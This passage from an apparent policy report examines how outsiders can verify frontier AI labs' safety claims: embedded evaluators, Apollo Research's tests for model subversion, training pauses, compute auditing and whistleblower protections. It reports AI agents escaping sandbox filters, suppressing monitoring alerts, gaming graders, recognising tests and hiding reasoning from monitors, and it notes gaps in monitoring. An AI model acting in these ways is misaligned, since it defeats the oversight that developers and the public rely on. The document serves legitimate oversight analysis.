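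Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in the first published assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but a company protecting a commercial lead would also give it. Amodei had promised not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Edwards had predicted in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the assessment largely supports her prediction.

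METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether findings depended on the redacted material. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The access also exposed a misleading sentence. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was literally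 true if the figure was 1.97, so checking only its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Only someone with the private report could see how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
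- Goodfire analyses the internals of models to help monitor and debug training runs. It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitors.
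- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but this is less than Altman had promised. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot gives Transluce information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but not access comparable to an employee's. The pilot covers "a handful" of models and some of the internal tests. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions.

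NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might deter an employee with bad news, particularly since OpenAI has dismissed researchers over contact with METR.

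OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even so, an assessor can see very sensitive material on one subject and have far less freedom than an employee, who can look into other teams' work and ask about it. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and called the assessors credible, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention. The published terms support his conclusion. Altman could still keep the pledge later, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

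Transluce's agreement also lets it study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars it from publishing results about such models. Its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding mainly on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce's publishing restriction therefore covers the models that most justify having evaluators inside, and the public will learn less about them than about other models.

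### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Six days after the September pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's staff, both in a personal capacity, so some of them were asking for better terms for their own work. Even so, the five conditions are more precise than the accord, and outsiders can compare the arrangements with them.

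| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and do no other significant business with the company | METR took no payment but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations cover different risks | SecureBio and Accenture also take part | Four organisations, concentrating on alignment and monitoring |
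| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | METR published its conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| The company cannot retaliate for unwelcome findings | Anthropic can revoke access | Transluce can take disputes to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI controls access |
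| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic calls it "employee-like" | Transluce says it is not |

Goodfire fits the first condition least well. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The public should not count Goodfire's research as an independent check, though that doesn't make it less useful to OpenAI.

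Anthropic comes closer to the fifth condition than OpenAI, but METR's readers saw little of the evidence METR gathered through its access. The forum's letter allows redactions that protect critical intellectual property, so Anthropic could argue that it complied with the third condition. Neither company can fully meet the fourth condition through a voluntary arrangement, because it can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator it dislikes, and the signatories wanted funding that would continue even in that case.

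### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo Research defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas the team will examine. OpenAI words these areas as claims that each need different evidence.

1. "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo can read training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, and can test versions of a model saved at different stages. A task that rewarded the model for fooling the program that graded it would count against the claim. The risk is real, since earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. However, OpenAI is providing "relevant" training data, and a harmful task could be in the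 part that nobody thought relevant.

2. "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." Apollo can run its own tests here, so it depends less on OpenAI's records. The danger is that the model recognises the test. In August Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. A clean result would support the claim as worded, which concerns only what the tests brought out.

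3. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." Apollo will see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, which leaves out anything the monitors missed. Suppose staff ran 10 million agent sessions and the monitors missed 10 attempts. If Apollo read a random 10,000 of the unflagged sessions, it would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. OpenAI has itself disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

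4. "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable." Apollo can induce models to plan something forbidden in a test and see whether the monitors find the plan in the model's written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the user, while in newer models this is no longer visible. If models can also plan subversion without writing it down, a clean monitoring record from internal use means very little.

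Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found a training task that rewarded models for switching off a safety check, OpenAI could ask it to remove the task's description. The public might then learn that training had encouraged subversion and that OpenAI had withheld the evidence, along with how much Apollo thought this mattered.

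Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week on one group of machines, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo confirms it independently, for instance from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo cannot get the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would not know whether the engineer was mistaken, OpenAI was unable to confirm the statement, or OpenAI did not want it made public.

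OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because a casual remark may be wrong and the company would suffer the bad publicity. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over the kind of evidence that documents are least likely to contain, which makes Apollo's right to disclose a refusal valuable. During METR's pilot earlier in the year, a company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. If Apollo reports several refusals on a single claim, regulators and journalists will know to ask about that claim.

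As of early December, neither Apollo nor Transluce had published findings from these pilots.

### How far the audit promises can be checked

The claim that a company has hired an auditor belongs in grade 1. Claims about the auditor's access and specific findings belong in grade 2, since a second reviewer with the same access could test them. The claim that the auditor is independent belongs in grade 4 because, under the accord as it stands, a company can call almost any outside firm independent without saying anything false. A standard for independence, with a body to apply it, would move that claim to grade 2. The claim that the company did not deceive its auditor belongs in grade 3, and would stay there until somebody can carry out an AAL-4 audit.

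| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| The company has hired an outside auditor or evaluator | 1 | 1 |
| The auditor is independent, in the accord's undefined sense | 4 | 2, with a defined standard and a body that oversees auditors |
| The audit was thorough | 4 where no standard applies | 2, with published assurance levels |
| The evaluator received the access that the company described | 2 | 2 |
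| Redactions did not hide anything that would change the conclusions | 2 | 2 |
| Apollo's tests did not elicit subversion | 2 | 2 |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | 3 | 3, with better evidence from wider access to logs |
| The company did not materially deceive its auditor | 3 | 2, if AAL-4 audits become feasible |

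## The 2026 training pauses and limits on pace

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had held back work on their most capable models. A company that keeps such a promise produces nothing for outsiders to inspect, so a verifier has to establish that for some days or weeks the company did not run certain programs on any of its machines.

### What the two companies promised

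OpenAI disclosed its first pause after it had happened. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) mentioned a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, but did not give the dates. OpenAI said it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training runs and tests.

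The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's filters to reach a public chatbot on the internet, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

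On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. It may last longer if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also promised that day to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes future models more capable.

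These promises allow a lot of work to continue. OpenAI could train smaller models in August, and Anthropic can continue reinforcement learning and experiments throughout its delay. Anthropic did not promise a later release, although some coverage described its promise that way, including Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Whether the next Claude comes out late is therefore not a test of whether Anthropic kept its promise.

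### What an outsider could have seen

ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API ran normally during the September pause, so customers had no sign of it. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and later said it had begun on the 20th. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision to halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. A reader of that story would think the pause began on 25 September and would probably attribute it to a different incident. The date OpenAI later gave may be correct, but outsiders had no independent evidence to confirm it.

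Outsiders also had no way to check whether the condition for ending the pause had been met, because OpenAI had said it would resume only when OpenAI itself was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to observe, because a delay is measured against a plan and only Anthropic knew the plan. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. A chart that Anthropic published four days later included unreleased models, so it did have other work for its chips. This makes the first commenter's suspicion possible but doesn't show that it is likely. An auditor could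 largely settle the question by reading the training schedules and computing reservations that Anthropic made before it decided on the delay.

The 14-day wait begins when a model counts as "new", a moment outsiders cannot see. Developers tend to improve models in small steps, so if Anthropic trains last month's model a little further, staff could argue that the result is not a new frontier model and use it at once. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", but developers could make the same argument under that wording.

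Even a promise that Anthropic keeps in full may not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted only as an experiment, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it the whole time AI was taking over that research. These estimates are guesses about the future, but they suggest that the six-week delay, which made the headlines, matters less than the 14-day wait.

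### How far off the outside estimates were

Outsiders regularly estimate how much computing power went into a released model, but they can rarely compare their estimates with the developer's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

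The next day Vladimir Nesov, an experienced estimator, revised his figures for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had inferred the models' size partly from what Anthropic seemed to earn on each answer, then assumed how much text a developer would use to train a model of that size. Training compute is usually estimated from these two figures at six operations per parameter per training token, counting only the parameters active for each token in this type of model.

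| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The two guesses differ by a factor of four, and Nesov moved from one to the other because Anthropic published a sentence about its training. Similarly, in 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, added a note to an article after Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison.

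If outsiders can be wrong by a factor of four about the training compute of a finished model that they can use every day, they are very unlikely to notice that a run started three weeks early. By Kaplan's figure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would seem to fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, though public estimates would have put some of them above it.

### The traces of a large training run

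A run of 10²⁶ operations still needs a great deal of equipment. Take chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what Nvidia's H100 manages at 40% of its rated speed. With 50,000 of them, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

A run of this size leaves several kinds of trace, and each has an innocent explanation:

- Chip inventories. The manufacturer and the owner of the data centre know where 50,000 chips went. Their records do not show what the chips did after delivery, and a chip that answers customers' questions can also train a model.
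- Power. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run draws 70 megawatts, which the electricity company will certainly notice. But a one-gigawatt site draws 14 times as much, and chips that serve customers can use nearly as much power as chips that train.
- Network traffic. In ordinary training, thousands of chips stop every few seconds to exchange updates, which gives their traffic and power use a regular rhythm. Serving tends to follow customers' working hours. Operators can smooth the power with batteries or dummy calculations, though, and engineers can split a run into groups of chips that exchange updates less often.
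- Cloud records. A cloud company knows which customer reserved which machines, for how long, and how it connected them. It usually does not know what program the customer ran.

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of the training time producing answers, as it does for customers. Small experiments are hard to tell apart from a large run by power use, because a hundred experiments on 500 chips each use about as much power as one run on 50,000 chips. Anthropic did not promise to leave its chips idle during its delay, so a verifier who saw its electricity bill might find no dip even if Anthropic kept its promise.

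The run is also small compared with what a leading developer spends. It uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The run would account for about 1.4% of that quarter's bill, so an accountant could not detect it from the total.

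Short pauses help the verifier in one way, because a company would need about 263,000 chips instead of 50,000 to fit the entire run into OpenAI's 11-day pause. But a company could also break its promise by letting an existing run continue, which takes no extra chips.

### Layers of verification

Researchers have studied this problem mostly for treaties between states. Baker and colleagues, in their July 2025 report, described six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart, whose report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came out a month earlier, gave more weight to access. They argued that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The Oxford group led by Harack concluded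 in July 2025 that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. The main tools are these:

| Method | What it can detect | What it assumes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks built into chips | Programs or models that differ from those the developer declared | The chip maker is honest and nobody has extracted the keys | Current chips can attest their software, though physical attacks have defeated several versions; a full record of past training needs new features |
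| Devices that record traffic between servers | Exchanges of data that do not fit the declared work | A device covers every relevant cable, and both sides trust it | Ordinary network taps exist; taps that neither side can manipulate need more development |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Chips that work while the developer declares them idle, and perhaps training disguised as serving | The developer cannot imitate the signals of permitted work | Power meters exist; reading them reliably when the developer tries to cheat is a research problem |
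| Inspections | Extra chips, cables or rooms at a known site | Inspectors know every site and can return without notice | Possible now, with permission |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Projects that the records leave out | Staff know about the projects and can speak safely | Possible now |

The traffic recorders would work together with replay, the method that checks a training run by repeating parts of it:

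1. The device takes hashes of a random sample of the data passing between servers. The data itself stays with the developer.
2. The developer declares which programs ran at that time and what data they used.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes, and a secure facility repeats the matching pieces of work.
4. If the repeated work does not produce the recorded traffic, the developer has to explain what the machines were really doing.

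A verifier might not need the replay to check a pause. If a developer says that a cluster of 50,000 chips did no training for 11 days, a sensor showing the regular pattern of activity typical of training would be enough to start an inquiry. The sensor data would not settle the matter, because the developer could reply that it was training a smaller model that the pause allowed.

Several layers are better than one only if they fail independently. If a developer that cheated had an even chance of getting past each of six independent layers, it would get past all of them one time in 64. But the three technical layers monitor only machines that the verifier already knows about. A developer that trains in an undeclared building gets past all three, which raises its chance of escaping detection to one in eight.

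Some systems built in 2026 could be part of such a scheme. AFTUNE, the spot-checking prototype described earlier, could recheck samples of declared fine-tuning runs. Apple's ledger of the Private Cloud Compute machines in Google's data centres is meant to be a complete list, which is the hardest thing for a verifier to get, but it covers only one service, and the companies involved want it to be accurate. OpenAI says it now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could start with the jobs connected to that system and check which ones stopped during a pause and when they resumed. None of these systems would reveal a job that someone had kept off the list.

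### Publishing how a company uses its computing power

An American company could make its pace easier to check without waiting for new chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log all its work, including the chips and hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. The developer would convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. It would publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

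In one example, a company that is not slowing down uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 2% to serve customers whose conversations it then uses for training, which brings the capabilities share to 66%. It uses another 19% to serve other customers and 8% for safeguards and other research, and leaves 7% idle. A company that slowed down might cut the capabilities share to 20% and use most of the difference to serve customers. The chips would stay just as busy, so power readings alone could not confirm the change.

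The published report would also describe about 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 10% of that computing secretly went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one capabilities project about 96% of the time, but if the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description, which could be difficult because some work, such as an experiment to make training more stable, may help both safety and capabilities.

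Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about computing that a partner supplies outside the log and capabilities work that staff misclassify, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

If this means 6% of all the company's computing, an audit that accurate could check a promise to do less of something much better than a promise to do none of it. In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for the run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days, so the audit could miss an entire forbidden run. But if a company promises to cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%, an error of six points means the true figure is at most 26%, which is still a large cut.

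Anthropic has published a first version of such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans for evaluators from several organisations to monitor these numbers. They could compare the computing allocation before and after the pretraining delay began, which would give outsiders much better evidence than they have now.

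Even with staff working inside Anthropic, METR estimated the speed of the company's progress with a wide margin of error. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. If Anthropic promised to slow its progress by a fifth, this kind of assessment could not confirm that it had.

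### Limits based on a model's test results

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on levels of pretraining loss, among other measures, and promise not to go below each level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls as models get better at predicting text. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

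A verifier could check this limit on a named model in an afternoon. It would run the pretrained model, perhaps inside an enclave, on texts that were unpublished when training ended, and calculate the loss. The verifier would not need to know how many chips or what methods the developer used, so the limit would remain meaningful after training became cheaper.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but warned of drawbacks. One drawback is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stop just above the agreed loss and then make the model much more capable without crossing the limit. The second half of the promise would also have to define "well enough" by a test that the model and its monitors can pass or fail. The verifier measures only the models it is given,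 so a developer could keep a better one to itself.

### Proving that nothing was trained

All of these methods depend on a complete list of the company's computers. A verifier can confirm that every machine on a list did no forbidden training, but to conclude that the company did none, the verifier must also know that the list includes every machine the company owns, rents, borrows or uses through a partner.

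Such a list would naturally start where the chips are made. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and each chip can carry a serial number and a secret key. The verifier would record the chips as they leave the factory, match them with declared data centres, and investigate any that are missing. A chip can also help to prove its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a signed challenge within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the sender.

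The number of chips makes this difficult. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to roughly 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If records of where those chips went were 95% complete, the missing 5% would equal 100,000 H100s, twice the number in the example run. Other types of chips and other quarters would add to that gap. Chips made before the record-keeping began would need a separate search.

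A common reply is that large runs are hard to hide anyway. A secret data centre with 50,000 chips needs a building, a 70-megawatt power supply, cooling equipment and outside suppliers, and satellites can photograph it. Dozens of engineers have to keep the run going for two months, and any of them might talk. A company has less power than a state to silence these people, and its landlord, electricity company and cloud provider have their own lawyers to help them resist pressure. I would not expect a large American developer to build a secret data centre to get around a self-imposed six-week delay.

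This reply is stronger for secret buildings than for a secret training run inside a known data centre, where the power, staff and suppliers are already in place for other reasons.

The reply also weakens as training becomes more efficient. backslashN took Kaplan's figures as bad news for any plan that relies on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5 and that methods found since then cut the requirement to a third, so a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. If the requirement kept falling by two-thirds every year, a developer could match Fable 5 two years later with about 5,600 chips in 58 days. That would be a serious problem for a pause meant to last years, though it hardly matters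 for a six-week delay.

### Grading the pace claims

An auditor with access to job logs, schedules and cloud records could check whether a particular run stopped, so that claim belongs in grade 2. The claim that no covered training took place anywhere belongs in grade 3, because an auditor would need the complete list of computers to check it. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were good enough to resume training belongs in grade 4, because the company published no standard that an outsider could apply.

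| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| The company announced a pause or delay | 1 | 1 |
| A named OpenAI training run stopped on the stated dates | 2 | 2, with sensors or attested logs to test the records |
| OpenAI did no covered training or evaluation on any machine | 3 | 2 for large runs if chip accounting works; 3 for small ones |
| Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November | 2 | 2 |
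| Anthropic does not start pretraining the model before January | 3 | 2, if chip accounting works |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | 2 for recorded access; 3 for purpose | 2 for recorded access; 3 for purpose |
| A stated share of computing goes to capabilities research | 2 | 2, with a smaller margin of error |
| OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to resume training | 4 | 2, if OpenAI defines the standard in advance |
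| The pause slowed progress towards dangerous capabilities | 4 | 4 |

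## Employees as a check: the disputes at OpenAI

If a developer secretly trained a model during a pause, or hid records from its auditor, some of its staff would know. People who trust a developer's promises often assume that one of those employees would speak up. OpenAI's disputes with its staff in 2024 and 2026 show what employees can lose by speaking up.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

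The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its exit papers included a threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the clause, told former employees that it would not enforce the clause against them, and promised not to cancel their equity. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed the terms.

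In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

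Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegal. In August a US senator asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

Changing the exit papers did not address pressure on current OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

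### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A week later the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership, and each described on social media what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) give the fullest accounts.

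| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni, who worked on keeping models easy to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang, a programme manager | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

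OpenAI disputes this. It said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, but Korbak says he was given that explanation, only verbally.

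Later reports pointed to a different outside contact. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), Constantin identified the contact as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear, which they might have done either to hide a leak or to protect their privacy.

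The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for a September article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They warned in their letter that the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak", and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

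OpenAI continued that work, signing METR as an embedded assessor in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. An internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR says the company strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The public evidence is not enough to tell which side is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets. But even justified dismissals can frighten other employees. A researcher who does not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to speak to outsiders less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without disclosing anything about the three cases by publishing the rules it applied and examples of permitted and forbidden conversations.

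Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reported that they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

### Warnings that stayed inside the company

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two other OpenAI employees used the normal route and emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In the longer version printed by Business Standard, the employees said OpenAI introduced no additional security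 protocols. The company said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

The public learned of the emails on 29 September, more than two months after the attack, through journalists who had seen them. Representative Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI over the summer, but House Democrats complained in an October letter that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

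Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised some security concerns internally even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

Employees have also exposed a specific breach that a company denied. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, recounted in a letter to Altman. An outsider using Bing could not have known that the board's approval was missing.

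### Whom the law protects

Whether an employee can safely report a concern depends on the employee's job, the subject of the report and who receives it.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Most other staff, contractors, lesser dangers that break no rule, the press and outside safety groups |
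| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Dangers that break no EU rule, private disclosures to safety groups, and in practice many staff outside Europe |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | Government, or people inside the company | The press, outside safety groups and vague or minor dangers |

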